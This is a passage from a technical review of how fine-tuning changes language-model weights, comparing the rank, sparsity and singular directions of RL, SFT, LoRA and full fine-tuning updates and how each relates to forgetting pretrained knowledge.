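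The success of these methods is therefore stronger evidence about redundancy than about size. A network seems to tolerate fairly large errors when they are scattered over many directions. This fits the geometry of diffuse updates, but it is weaker evidence about forgetting, because a good compressed copy behaves like the tuned model and so should have forgotten the same things.

Later methods treat the strong directions of an update separately. *Skill Weaving* describes Delta-CoMe as taking the SVD of the update and using more bits for the singular vectors with larger singular values. *D-QRELO* combines coarse rounding with a low-rank approximation of what remains, and needs no training or example data. These designs make sense if an update consists of a few strong directions and many weak ones.

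### High rank under an unchanged spectrum

A small Frobenius ratio does not by itself guarantee that an update is small in every direction, because a low-rank update concentrates its change in a few directions. Suppose W₀ has an effective rank of 1,000, measured as its squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of its largest singular value. Its Frobenius norm is then about 32 times its largest singular value. A rank-one update with a Frobenius ratio of 0.05 would have a singular value about 1.6 times the largest in W₀.

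While training all the weights of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, Biderman and colleagues took the SVD of the base matrix, the tuned matrix and their difference, ΔW. In the query matrix of layer 26, which has 4,096 rows and columns, the singular values of the tuned matrix were almost the same as those of the base matrix. Both decayed slowly, and it took about half the singular directions, roughly 2,000, to account for 90% of the squared Frobenius norm. The singular values of ΔW were smaller but decayed in a similar way.

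At the earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the updates already had 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA settings by this 90% measure. The rank rose with more training. It was higher in the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, than in the attention layers. It also seemed lower in the first and last layers than in the middle.

It may look odd that a change in thousands of directions leaves the singular values where they were. But a singular value can shift by no more than the spectral norm of the update. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, state this along with a companion bound:

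|σₖ(W) − σₖ(W₀)| ≤ spectral norm of ΔW, for every k

sum over k of (σₖ(W) − σₖ(W₀))² ≤ (Frobenius norm of ΔW)²

Neither bound depends on rank. If the random 4096 by 4096 update has a Frobenius norm of 1 and the base matrix has a norm of 20, their ratio is 0.05. The update has full rank, but its spectral norm is only about 0.03, while a typical singular value of the base matrix is about 0.31. So no singular value can move by more than a tenth of the typical one, and most will move far less. To a first approximation, a singular value with directions u and v changes by uᵀΔWv, which is usually around 0.0002 for this update. Biderman and colleagues make the same point with a simulation in which adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gives spectra much like those from full fine-tuning.

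An unchanged spectrum is also weak evidence that the matrix still maps inputs to outputs as it did before fine-tuning. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along its singular directions, but not what those directions are. Multiplying W₀ by a rotation would make its outputs wrong without changing any singular value.

The high rank also needs cautious interpretation. A matrix of random noise with 4,096 rows and columns would need about 2,090 directions to account for 90% of its squared norm, close to what Biderman and colleagues found for trained matrices. Much of the rank in an update could therefore come from small, scattered changes that do little for the new task. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing a matrix may take more directions than performing the task well. They also note that low-rank solutions may exist even though full fine-tuning typically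 doesn't find them, and that instruction tuning, which they did not analyze in this way, might produce lower ranks.

Different measures of effective rank can also make the same update look low-rank or high-rank. If an update has 10% of its squared norm in a single direction and 90% in random noise, the ratio of squared norms gives an effective rank of 10, because it depends entirely on the strongest direction. The 90% measure depends mostly on the noise and gives about 2,000.

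*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* shows that the ratio can be low even when the difference between two models doesn't come from fine-tuning. As a share of the matrix's dimensions, it was 0.080 for the real SFT update of OLMo 2 1B and 0.077 for the difference between two checkpoints that turned out to be unrelated, compared with 0.336 for random noise. Training evidently leaves some strong directions in almost any difference between trained networks, so a low value does not show that fine-tuning worked through a few directions.

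### Weights that only seem to stay the same

An update can also be sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Sparsity and low rank are different properties. The identity matrix, for example, has only one nonzero entry in each row but has full rank. RL, unlike SFT, once appeared to leave most of a model's weights unchanged, which would have directly explained why old knowledge survives it.

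Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) provided the main evidence in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* by comparing published models before and after RL. They use "RL" broadly, to include both methods that train on the model's own answers (PPO, GRPO and PRIME) and methods that learn from existing answers that people or programs have compared or rated (DPO, ORPO, SimPO and KTO).

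| Model after tuning | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO version | ORPO | 76.9% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, KTO version | KTO | 81.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO version | SimPO | 86.5% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
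| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% |

In the SFT stages Mukherjee and colleagues examined, only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same. The RL changes were spread across many layers, and in the four models for which they report rank, the update matrices had an average rank above 99% of the maximum. When they repeated two RL runs and trained only the weights that had changed the first time, the results matched or beat the originals on every test. They suggested that RL might preserve old abilities better than SFT because it changes fewer weights.

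In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that their RL updates were sparse when they trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. Every training method they tried, including SFT, gave full-rank updates. So neither sparsity nor rank could explain why RL forgot less in their experiments, and they looked to changes in the model's outputs instead.

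The effect comes from rounding. Between any power of two and the next, bfloat16 can represent only 128 evenly spaced values. Near 0.02, these values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of one millionth, common in RL, the usual optimizer moves a weight by roughly one millionth per step, so changing the stored value would take about 60 steps in the same direction. For a weight of 0.0005, the spacing is much finer, and two steps would be enough.

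Many training systems keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small steps add up, and round it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares the two copies during RL on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. In one run, 99.46% of the 32-bit weights changed at an optimizer update, but fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 weights did.

Mukherjee and colleagues' count also depends on their tolerance, because they treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights below about 0.001, bfloat16 can represent changes smaller than 0.00001, which their method missed. Zhu and colleagues' test amounts to checking whether the stored bits are the same. On a newer set of models, they found that 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The lowest RL figure came from a long run on a mixture of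 mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles.

RL and SFT updates therefore do differ, but mainly in size. If a system keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and a rounded weight is the same at the end of training as at the start, RL may still have changed the underlying weight, but by at most about 0.2% to 0.4% of its value. That limit is informative, particularly after the roughly 8,000 training steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

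Researchers explain the small changes in two ways, which may both be right. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute them to the training data. SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged in two others. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main factor. RL usually needs a low rate, and in the paper's tests, rates above about five millionths made training unstable. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Sparsity also occurs outside RL. In the *TopoTuner* measurements, full fine-tuning on GSM8K left 69% to 85% of the weights within a millionth of their old values.

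Rounding also makes the near-full ranks less informative than they seem. It adds tiny errors across a matrix, and those errors alone can give the stored difference full rank. If someone merged a rank-16 LoRA update into bfloat16 weights and then subtracted the base model, the result would usually look full-rank.

### Does RL avoid the strongest directions?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the important difference between RL and SFT is where they change the weights. In their account, RL on the model's own answers keeps each step small because the model trains on text to which it already assigns high probability. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers those steps away from the strongest singular directions, where the loss curves steeply. Rounding hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

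They derive a limit on the size of each step. If the output distribution moves by at most K, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), and its curvature is at least μ in every direction the step can take, the step's length is at most about √(2K/μ). This gives much less assurance about a whole run, because thousands of short steps can add up to a long one. The limit is also very loose where μ is close to zero, and it doesn't restrict the steps' direction, so the claim about direction rests on experiments.

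Zhu and colleagues compared the strongest singular directions before and after training. RL rotated them very little, and SFT rotated them much more. The comparison included two models that others had trained from Qwen3-14B-Base to similar mathematics scores, one with SFT and one with RL. Their similar scores hold new learning roughly fixed, which strengthens the comparison. But smaller updates generally rotate these directions less, wherever they fall, so the result alone can't show whether RL avoided the strong directions or just changed the weights less.

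They then kept only the strongest singular components of each base matrix and marked the largest entries of the result as principal weights, a substitute for measuring curvature that takes less compute. The weights that RL visibly changed were principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. Five RL runs from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, with different data and algorithms, also tended to change the same places. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the positions changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

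Rounding could produce much of this pattern, since principal weights tend to be large and bfloat16 rounds away more of the change in large weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap fell further when they excluded principal weights that were also small, but rounding would cause that too. They also rotated or reordered parts of some layers without changing the model's function, and the agreement between runs dropped to chance in those layers. This shows that the pretrained weights determine where the visible changes fall, but it doesn't separate the effect of the singular directions from that of weight size, because rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are large.

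Their training experiments are more persuasive. When they allowed RL to change only the principal weights, half of the total, the model learned more slowly than under any other restriction they tried. When they allowed it to change only weights that were small or not principal, about 70% of the total, training closely followed the unrestricted run and ended with similar accuracy. PiSSA, a form of LoRA that starts its adapter in the strongest singular directions of W₀, did no better than ordinary LoRA in RL and often collapsed at higher learning rates. Rounding may still have slowed the principal-only run, and repeating it entirely in 32-bit numbers would help show whether it did.

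This argument is only indirect for pretrained knowledge, though, because Zhu and colleagues measured mathematics scores and the distance between the new and old output distributions. Avoiding the strong directions protects old knowledge only if the knowledge is stored in those directions.

### Tuning one band of directions at a time

Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption more directly in *Least but not Last*. They sorted the singular components of each base matrix by strength, initialized a LoRA adapter from a chosen band and froze the rest. PiSSA uses the strongest band, while MiLoRA, a method meant to reduce forgetting, uses the weakest. The researchers also tested bands in between.

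Most of their experiments used an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, with 768 components in a typical matrix and bands of 32. They tuned it on eleven other image datasets and measured how many points of ImageNet accuracy it lost. These are the results for Caltech101, a set of object photographs:

| Band starts at component | Accuracy on the new task | ImageNet accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
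| 0 (strongest, PiSSA) | 91.7% | 7.2 |
| 128 | 91.5% | 3.4 |
| 256 | 91.7% | 4.0 |
| 512 | 91.6% | 3.5 |
| 736 (weakest, MiLoRA) | 91.8% | 5.8 |

New learning was almost the same in every band, but forgetting was higher at both ends, giving a U-shaped curve that grew more pronounced with longer training. Averaged over the eleven datasets, the loss was 6.5 points for the strongest band and 2.6 for the one starting at component 256. Both had rank 32, so rank can't account for the difference. Ordinary LoRA, also at rank 32, lost 8.8 points on average, more than the 7.1 for full fine-tuning.

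The language results are less clear. Quercia and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B in bands of 128 out of 4,096 components. They measured forgetting by how badly the tuned model predicted the words that the base model would have chosen. On mathematics, at the highest learning rate that seemed stable, forgetting was 7.2 in the strongest band, 3.6 to 3.8 in the three intermediate bands and 5.0 in the weakest. But accuracy in the strongest and weakest bands varied by more than 20 points between runs, and the researchers attribute variation this large to runs with exploding gradients. On common-sense questions, where the runs were stable, forgetting was 3.21 in the weakest band and 3.14 to 3.17 in the intermediate ones. The U-shape in language models, with more forgetting at both ends, may therefore reflect unstable training more than stored knowledge.

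A lower learning rate also changed the ranking. With the gentler settings from the original PiSSA work, training the strongest band caused forgetting of only 3.3 on mathematics, less than training any intermediate band at the high rate. It also led to less learning, with a score of 39.5% compared with about 43% for the intermediate bands.

To find out why the weakest band did so badly in the image model, Quercia and colleagues deleted the base model's components one at a time and measured the damage. The damage decreased steadily from the strongest component to the weakest, so by this test old abilities depend mostly on the strong components. They then expressed the tuned matrix W in the singular directions of the base matrix, as U₀ᵀWV₀. Before tuning, this is a diagonal matrix of singular values, so any later change shows which components training altered. Training the weakest band had also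 altered the strongest components, even though they were nominally frozen.

This is possible because choosing a band fixes only where the adapter starts. Training can then turn both of LoRA's thin matrices towards whatever directions reduce the new loss. An adapter built from weak components also starts with small values, so the first few steps may outweigh its starting direction. In *SDC-LoRA*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed this drift in language models, where LoRA updates that began in weak directions moved progressively towards the strong ones. Shrinking only the gradients along the strong directions of W₀ reduced forgetting on tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and common sense in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 chat model, with equal or better results in mathematics and code.

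### Which directions hold the old knowledge?

The drift could reconcile some of these results. If the strong directions carry most of the old abilities, tuning them damages those abilities directly, and tuning the weakest band does so once the update has drifted. Tuning intermediate bands may interfere less with the strong components, as Quercia and colleagues suggest.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* also supports the importance of strong directions, though more modestly. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalizes changes that connect the strongest input directions of W₀ to its strongest output directions:

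penalty = λ × (Frobenius norm of Uₖᵀ ΔW Vₖ)²

Here Uₖ and Vₖ hold the k strongest singular directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper's estimate of curvature was only partly concentrated in these directions. In the first attention layer, a block covering 5% of the matrix in singular coordinates captured about 20% of the squared gradients, four times its share. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics lowered its average on six tests outside mathematics from 54.1 to 52.7 with ordinary SFT and to 53.4 with the penalty. The penalty prevented about half of this small loss, and mathematics scores were slightly higher with it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rose with or without the penalty, so there was no overall loss to prevent.

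Researchers disagree more about the weak directions. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, conclude that a model can reuse its strong components for new tasks, while the weak ones are task-specific and need substantial adaptation. Quercia and colleagues assume instead that the weak directions hold rarer knowledge, which also needs protection. Deleting weak components did little harm in their image model, but losing a few rare facts would barely change a score averaged over a broad test. None of these experiments tracked individual facts, so the question remains open for the kind of knowledge that researchers later recover.

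Wi and Park also argue that forgetting comes from the uncontrolled growth of an adapter's singular values, and their method limits that growth. Their explanation therefore depends partly on the size of the update.

Another reason to doubt that weak directions can be changed safely is that the singular values of W₀ measure how strongly the matrix responds to a direction, not how often old inputs contain it. A direction that is common in old inputs may have a singular value near zero because the base matrix was trained to suppress it. Deleting that component would change almost nothing, but an update that gives the direction a strong output would disturb every old input that contains it, even if the update never drifted towards the strong directions. To distinguish this damage from the effects of drift, an experiment would have to confine the update to weak directions throughout training and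 measure how strongly old inputs lie along them.

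## LoRA and full fine-tuning compared on code and mathematics

Unrestricted training tends to produce high-rank updates, so researchers have to impose a low rank to test whether it protects old knowledge. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA usually reduced forgetting, but at the expense of learning the new material. The reduction in forgetting was large for code and almost absent for mathematics, and later experiments show that it depends heavily on the learning rate.

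### How the comparison worked

Biderman and colleagues trained models on each subject, code and mathematics, in two ways. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning, they used questions with answers, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, and went through the data up to 16 times. In each setting, they trained one model with full fine-tuning and three with LoRA, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The LoRA adapters covered all the weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers.

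HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, measured learning in code as the share of attempts that passed every test. GSM8K measured learning in mathematics. Forgetting was measured by mean accuracy on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday event), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Guessing would average about 0.33. The most lightly trained LoRA models scored around 0.65, presumably close to the base model's score.

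The researchers also searched for a good learning rate for each method. In instruction tuning, LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. But in the settings they list for continued pretraining, the two methods used the same rate on code, and LoRA's was only four times higher on mathematics. LoRA may therefore have been trained with too low a rate in continued pretraining, where it fell furthest behind full fine-tuning.

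### Results

In each cell below, the score on the new subject comes before the score on the old tasks.

| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, r = 256 | LoRA, r = 64 | LoRA, r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 0.263 / 0.545 | 0.224 / 0.617 | 0.196 / 0.626 | 0.162 / 0.635 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 0.293 / 0.618 | 0.202 / 0.616 | 0.163 / 0.627 | 0.158 / 0.637 |
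| Code, instruction tuning, 4 epochs | 0.470 / 0.512 | 0.498 / 0.631 | 0.417 / 0.632 | 0.358 / 0.652 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning, 4 epochs | 0.642 / 0.590 | 0.625 / 0.599 | 0.624 / 0.608 | 0.580 / 0.616 |

When trained on code, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at every rank. Long instruction tuning caused the largest losses. After 16 epochs, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on the old tasks, while the rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. Full fine-tuning had lost about three quarters of the base model's advantage over guessing on these tests, and rank-64 LoRA had lost a little under half.

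In mathematics, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning nearly disappeared at rank 256. After 16 epochs of instruction tuning, LoRA scored 0.567 on the old tasks and full fine-tuning scored 0.559. Continued pretraining on mathematics caused the least forgetting. Biderman and colleagues note that the web pages used for this training are mostly English sentences, so they probably differed less from the original pretraining text than Python did.

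A drop on these benchmarks doesn't show whether the model has permanently lost the underlying knowledge. Long training on code could make a model worse at ranking sentences about everyday life without removing what it knows about it. Finding out would require a relearning test on each tuned model, like the one Zheng and colleagues ran with invented biographies. Without such a test, we can't rule out that full fine-tuning hid more of the old knowledge than LoRA did but overwrote no more of it.

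### Does LoRA forget less only because it learns less?

Biderman and colleagues plotted learning against forgetting for every checkpoint, which makes it possible to compare models that have learned equally much.

In continued pretraining on code, most of LoRA's advantage on the old tasks disappears when the two methods are compared at similar HumanEval scores. The rank-256 LoRA model needed 20 billion tokens to reach 0.224 on HumanEval, while full fine-tuning reached 0.218 with 4 billion. At those points, LoRA scored 0.617 on the old tasks and full fine-tuning scored 0.599. This gap of 0.018 is a quarter of the 0.072 gap after both had trained on 20 billion tokens.

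In instruction tuning on code, LoRA still did better on the old tasks than full fine-tuning when the two had learned about the same amount. The rank-256 model scored 0.498 on HumanEval after four epochs and 0.631 on the old tasks, while full fine-tuning scored 0.497 and 0.446 after eight. Full fine-tuning after four epochs is arguably just as good a match, since its HumanEval score of 0.470 was lower by only about five problems. It then scored 0.512 on the old tasks, still well below LoRA. With a sampling setting that gives more varied answers, full fine-tuning also did better on HumanEval than the rank-256 model, so the two had not learned exactly the same amount.

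Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on mathematics. After 4 billion tokens of continued pretraining, it scored 0.224 on GSM8K and 0.629 on the old tasks. The best rank-256 LoRA checkpoint, after 16 billion tokens, was worse on both, at 0.203 and 0.620. In instruction tuning, full fine-tuning after two epochs and rank-256 LoRA after four both scored 0.599 on the old tasks, but full fine-tuning scored higher on GSM8K, at 0.641 compared with 0.625. The GSM8K difference is small, and each result comes from a single training run.

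Full fine-tuning also did well on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad mixture of conversations, mathematics, science and code. Its best checkpoint came after two epochs and scored 0.324 on GSM8K and 0.660 on the old tasks. Rank-256 LoRA peaked after four epochs, with 0.335 on GSM8K and 0.649 on the old tasks. Full fine-tuning did not forget more than every LoRA model until six epochs, when further training no longer helped it.

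Learning less does not fully explain why LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, at least in instruction tuning on code. But the trade-off curves do not show that low-rank updates generally protect pretrained knowledge.

### Weight decay, dropout and the size of the update

Biderman and colleagues also trained models on the code instructions to compare LoRA with two standard methods for preventing overfitting. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and attention dropout randomly switches off some of the connections between positions in the text. Models trained with either method learned and forgot about as much as models trained with ordinary full fine-tuning, although weight decay started to harm performance in the longer runs. Rank-256 LoRA learned as much as any of them and forgot much less.

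This result is useful in practice, but it isn't a good test of whether rank matters more than size. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas keeping the update small would require pulling them towards the base model's weights, W₀. A penalty on the distance from W₀ would have been more informative.

The rank and size of the updates probably also varied together in the main experiment. With α set to twice the rank r, LoRA doesn't scale down each direction as more are added, so a higher rank usually makes the whole update larger. Forgetting mostly increased with rank, but the larger size could have been the cause.

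### Models with the same accuracy

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested more directly whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. They tuned RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model than Llama-2-7B, on six classification tasks, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64. On four of the tasks, every LoRA model's accuracy was within about one percentage point of full fine-tuning. On the other two, which test common sense, the rank-64 model was more than three points less accurate than full fine-tuning.

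The researchers measured forgetting by hiding words in samples of RoBERTa's pretraining text and checking how badly each tuned model predicted them. Models tuned with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones on all six tasks. The researchers attributed this to LoRA itself rather than to learning the new task less well.

Their further experiments suggest that this conclusion is too strong. When they trained rank-8 LoRA on one of the tasks at several learning rates, the models ended with similar accuracy, but those trained at higher learning rates forgot more. At the highest learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. These LoRA runs all used the same rank, so rank can't explain why some forgot more than others. At a given rank r, fixing α at 8 also caused more forgetting than setting it to 2r, with about the same accuracy on the new task.

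Matching two models by their accuracy on the new task is a weak comparison, because accuracy can stop rising while the weights continue to change. In the same runs, forgetting kept increasing after accuracy had levelled off. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy even if one has trained well past the point where it learned the task.

LoRA's advantage also disappeared when *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B new knowledge and counted how many benchmark questions the model learned and forgot. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, both methods learned 168 questions, but full fine-tuning forgot 188 and LoRA forgot 176. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, LoRA learned slightly more than full fine-tuning (193 against 191) and forgot more (286 against 264). The set-up was unusual, with plain gradient descent and rank-16 adapters only in the attention layers,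 but the result fits the suspicion that LoRA's advantage depends on the training recipe.

### Changing the learning rate

Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning only at the learning rates that give the best scores on the new task can make full fine-tuning look worse at preserving old abilities than it has to be. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* tested this by including runs at many learning rates and checkpoints from the middle of training. The experiments used GPT-2 small with data for mathematics, code and general instructions, and measured forgetting by the loss on held-out pretraining text.

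For every LoRA checkpoint, there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. The same held for Llama-2-7B after one epoch on the mathematics instructions that Biderman and colleagues used. Keeping only the learning rate that produced the most learning reproduced their finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if its learning rate is lower.

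The GPT-2 results are also evidence against the idea that low rank protects pretrained knowledge. Higher-rank LoRA generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than lower-rank. So although lower-rank adapters may forget less after a fixed amount of training, they seem to forget more for a given amount of learning.

This criticism probably applies to the code results of Biderman and colleagues, though nobody has shown how much of the gap it explains. In their two-epoch sweep, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning was five times higher for code than for mathematics, and two other rates for code reached at least 90% of the best score. A lower rate might have preserved more of the old abilities with little loss on HumanEval. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* doesn't settle this, because its large-model test covered only mathematics, where full fine-tuning already had the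 better trade-off in the original results.

Results for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, suggest that lowering the learning rate isn't always enough to prevent forgetting. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) tuned CLIP to classify satellite images and measured how much of its accuracy it kept on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday things. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% on the satellite images and kept 41.2% of the CIFAR-100 accuracy, while LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Lowering the learning rate helped full fine-tuning, but it still kept only 55.0% at the lowest of four rates, compared with 3.7% at the highest.

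The disagreement may have more to do with the type of model or the range of learning rates that each group tried than with how far the new data are from the old. Distance fits some of the results, since LoRA did best on code and satellite images and worst on mathematics in English. But LoRA also kept far more of CLIP's old accuracy after training on photographs of pets, which are not far from CLIP's old data, and GPT-2 forgot less with full fine-tuning even on code.

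### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) examines when LoRA can match full fine-tuning on the new task. John Schulman and others at the company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate for each case. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided that it was applied to all layers, especially the MLP layers, and had enough trainable parameters for the data. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. However, large batch sizes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help.

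The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, as in Biderman and colleagues' instruction tuning. A poorly chosen rate can easily create a false difference between the methods. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a model to classify prompts for safety, with 15 runs per method. With learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. A later search found that the best rate for each method was a quarter of the one used. The original rates had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, which could account for the whole difference.

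The condition about trainable numbers helps explain why LoRA fell so far behind in continued pretraining. Thinking Machines cites evidence that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorizing typical training text takes at most around 1 bit per token. Rank-256 LoRA trains roughly 640 million numbers in Llama-2-7B, enough to store about 1.3 billion bits. Memorizing 20 billion tokens could take up to 20 billion bits, far more than the adapter can hold.

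By the same arithmetic, a rank-16 adapter could hold about 80 million bits, just enough for the 73 million tokens of code instructions, and a rank-64 adapter could hold about 320 million. But rank 64 scored well below full fine-tuning on HumanEval after four epochs, so a lack of capacity can't be the whole reason LoRA learned less.

Thinking Machines measured learning but not forgetting, though their explanation also bears on forgetting. Early in fine-tuning, training on one text changes the prediction for another roughly in proportion to the overlap between their gradients. They argue that LoRA on all layers approximately preserves these overlaps, which would explain why it learns new data as full fine-tuning does. If it also preserves the overlaps between new and old texts, LoRA should change predictions on the old texts about as much as full fine-tuning does for the same amount of learning.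 Any protection against forgetting would then have to come later in training, when the approximation is less reliable.

### Other adapters, and several tasks in a row

Fine-tuning methods with similar numbers of trainable parameters can cause different amounts of forgetting. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with three runs each and a learning rate tuned separately for each method. They measured forgetting by the increase in loss on Wikipedia text. Ordinary LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. DoRA, which trains the length of each row of a weight matrix separately from its direction, usually scored a little higher than LoRA on the new task but caused somewhat more forgetting. PiSSA, which starts from the strongest singular directions, often caused even more.

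Li, Lu and Liu then restored parts of the tuned matrices to their pretrained values. For all six methods, restoring the strongest singular components reduced forgetting more, on average, than restoring intermediate or weak ones. In some cases the change to the strong components was the smallest of the three, so size can't explain its larger effect. This supports the view that forgetting depends partly on which components an update changes.

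Their controls are unusual. Of 64 papers introducing adapter methods, they found only nine that clearly documented repeated runs of both the new method and its main baseline. Only seven documented choosing among at least three learning rates for each method on separate validation data. Many published claims that one adapter forgets less than another may therefore reflect differences in tuning or chance.

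Training on several tasks in a row makes the effect of rank harder to predict. Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained two sizes of an image classifier on birds, satellite images, natural scenes and sports. They report how many points of accuracy the models lost on earlier tasks by the end:

| Method | Numbers trained, smaller model | Points lost, smaller model | Points lost, larger model |
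|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.8 million | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| LoRA, r = 8 | 313,000 | 14.9 | 2.3 |
| PiSSA, r = 8 | 313,000 | 20.9 | 23.4 |
| LoRETTA | 57,000 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| WeGeFT | 54,000 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

In the smaller model, LoRA forgot twice as much as full fine-tuning, and raising its rank steadily reduced the forgetting. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that at a low rank, successive tasks interfere with one another because they have to share a few directions. That is plausible for the smaller model, but it doesn't explain why LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in the larger one, where rank 8 is an even smaller share of the available directions. LoRETTA, which builds its updates from chains of small tensors, and WeGeFT, which confines them to the space that the pretrained weights span, trained the fewest parameters and forgot little in either model. The number of trainable parameters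 therefore doesn't predict forgetting here any better than rank does.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates*, Soutif, Magistri and colleagues (2025) merged each task's adapter into the weights before starting the next task. The adapters' rank strongly affected how much the model forgot of both the pretraining task and the tasks that followed.

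A low forgetting score in such a sequence can also mean that the model learned little from the earlier tasks. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier language tasks with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still gave higher final accuracy, at 64.5% against 59.5%, so the fully fine-tuned model must have learned the tasks far better before it forgot part of them.

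Shuttleworth and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the LoRA adapter into the weights after each one. LoRA and full fine-tuning began with equal accuracy on the first task, but as training moved to later tasks, LoRA lost that accuracy faster at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. The researchers attribute this to a build-up of intruder dimensions.

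## New singular directions in LoRA-tuned weights and the forgetting they cause

Shuttleworth and colleagues found new singular directions, which they call intruder dimensions, in LoRA-tuned weights. These directions almost never appear after full fine-tuning, and shrinking them in a tuned model reverses part of its forgetting. These findings complicate the claim that a low-rank update preserves old knowledge.

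### A test for new directions

The test compares the singular directions of the tuned matrix W with those of the base matrix W₀. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. An output direction y of the tuned matrix is an intruder if, ignoring signs,

cos(y, uᵢ) < ε for every i,

where the uᵢ are all the output directions of W₀ and ε is a cutoff that the researcher chooses. To count the intruders in a model, Shuttleworth and colleagues take the ten strongest output directions of each tuned matrix, compare each one with every uᵢ, and add up those that meet the condition. They repeat the count for a range of cutoffs.

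A direction can have a low cosine with every uᵢ even when the uᵢ span the whole space. Its squared cosines with them add up to 1, so an equal mix of 4,096 base directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. An intruder can therefore be a new mixture of base directions that lies within the space they already span.

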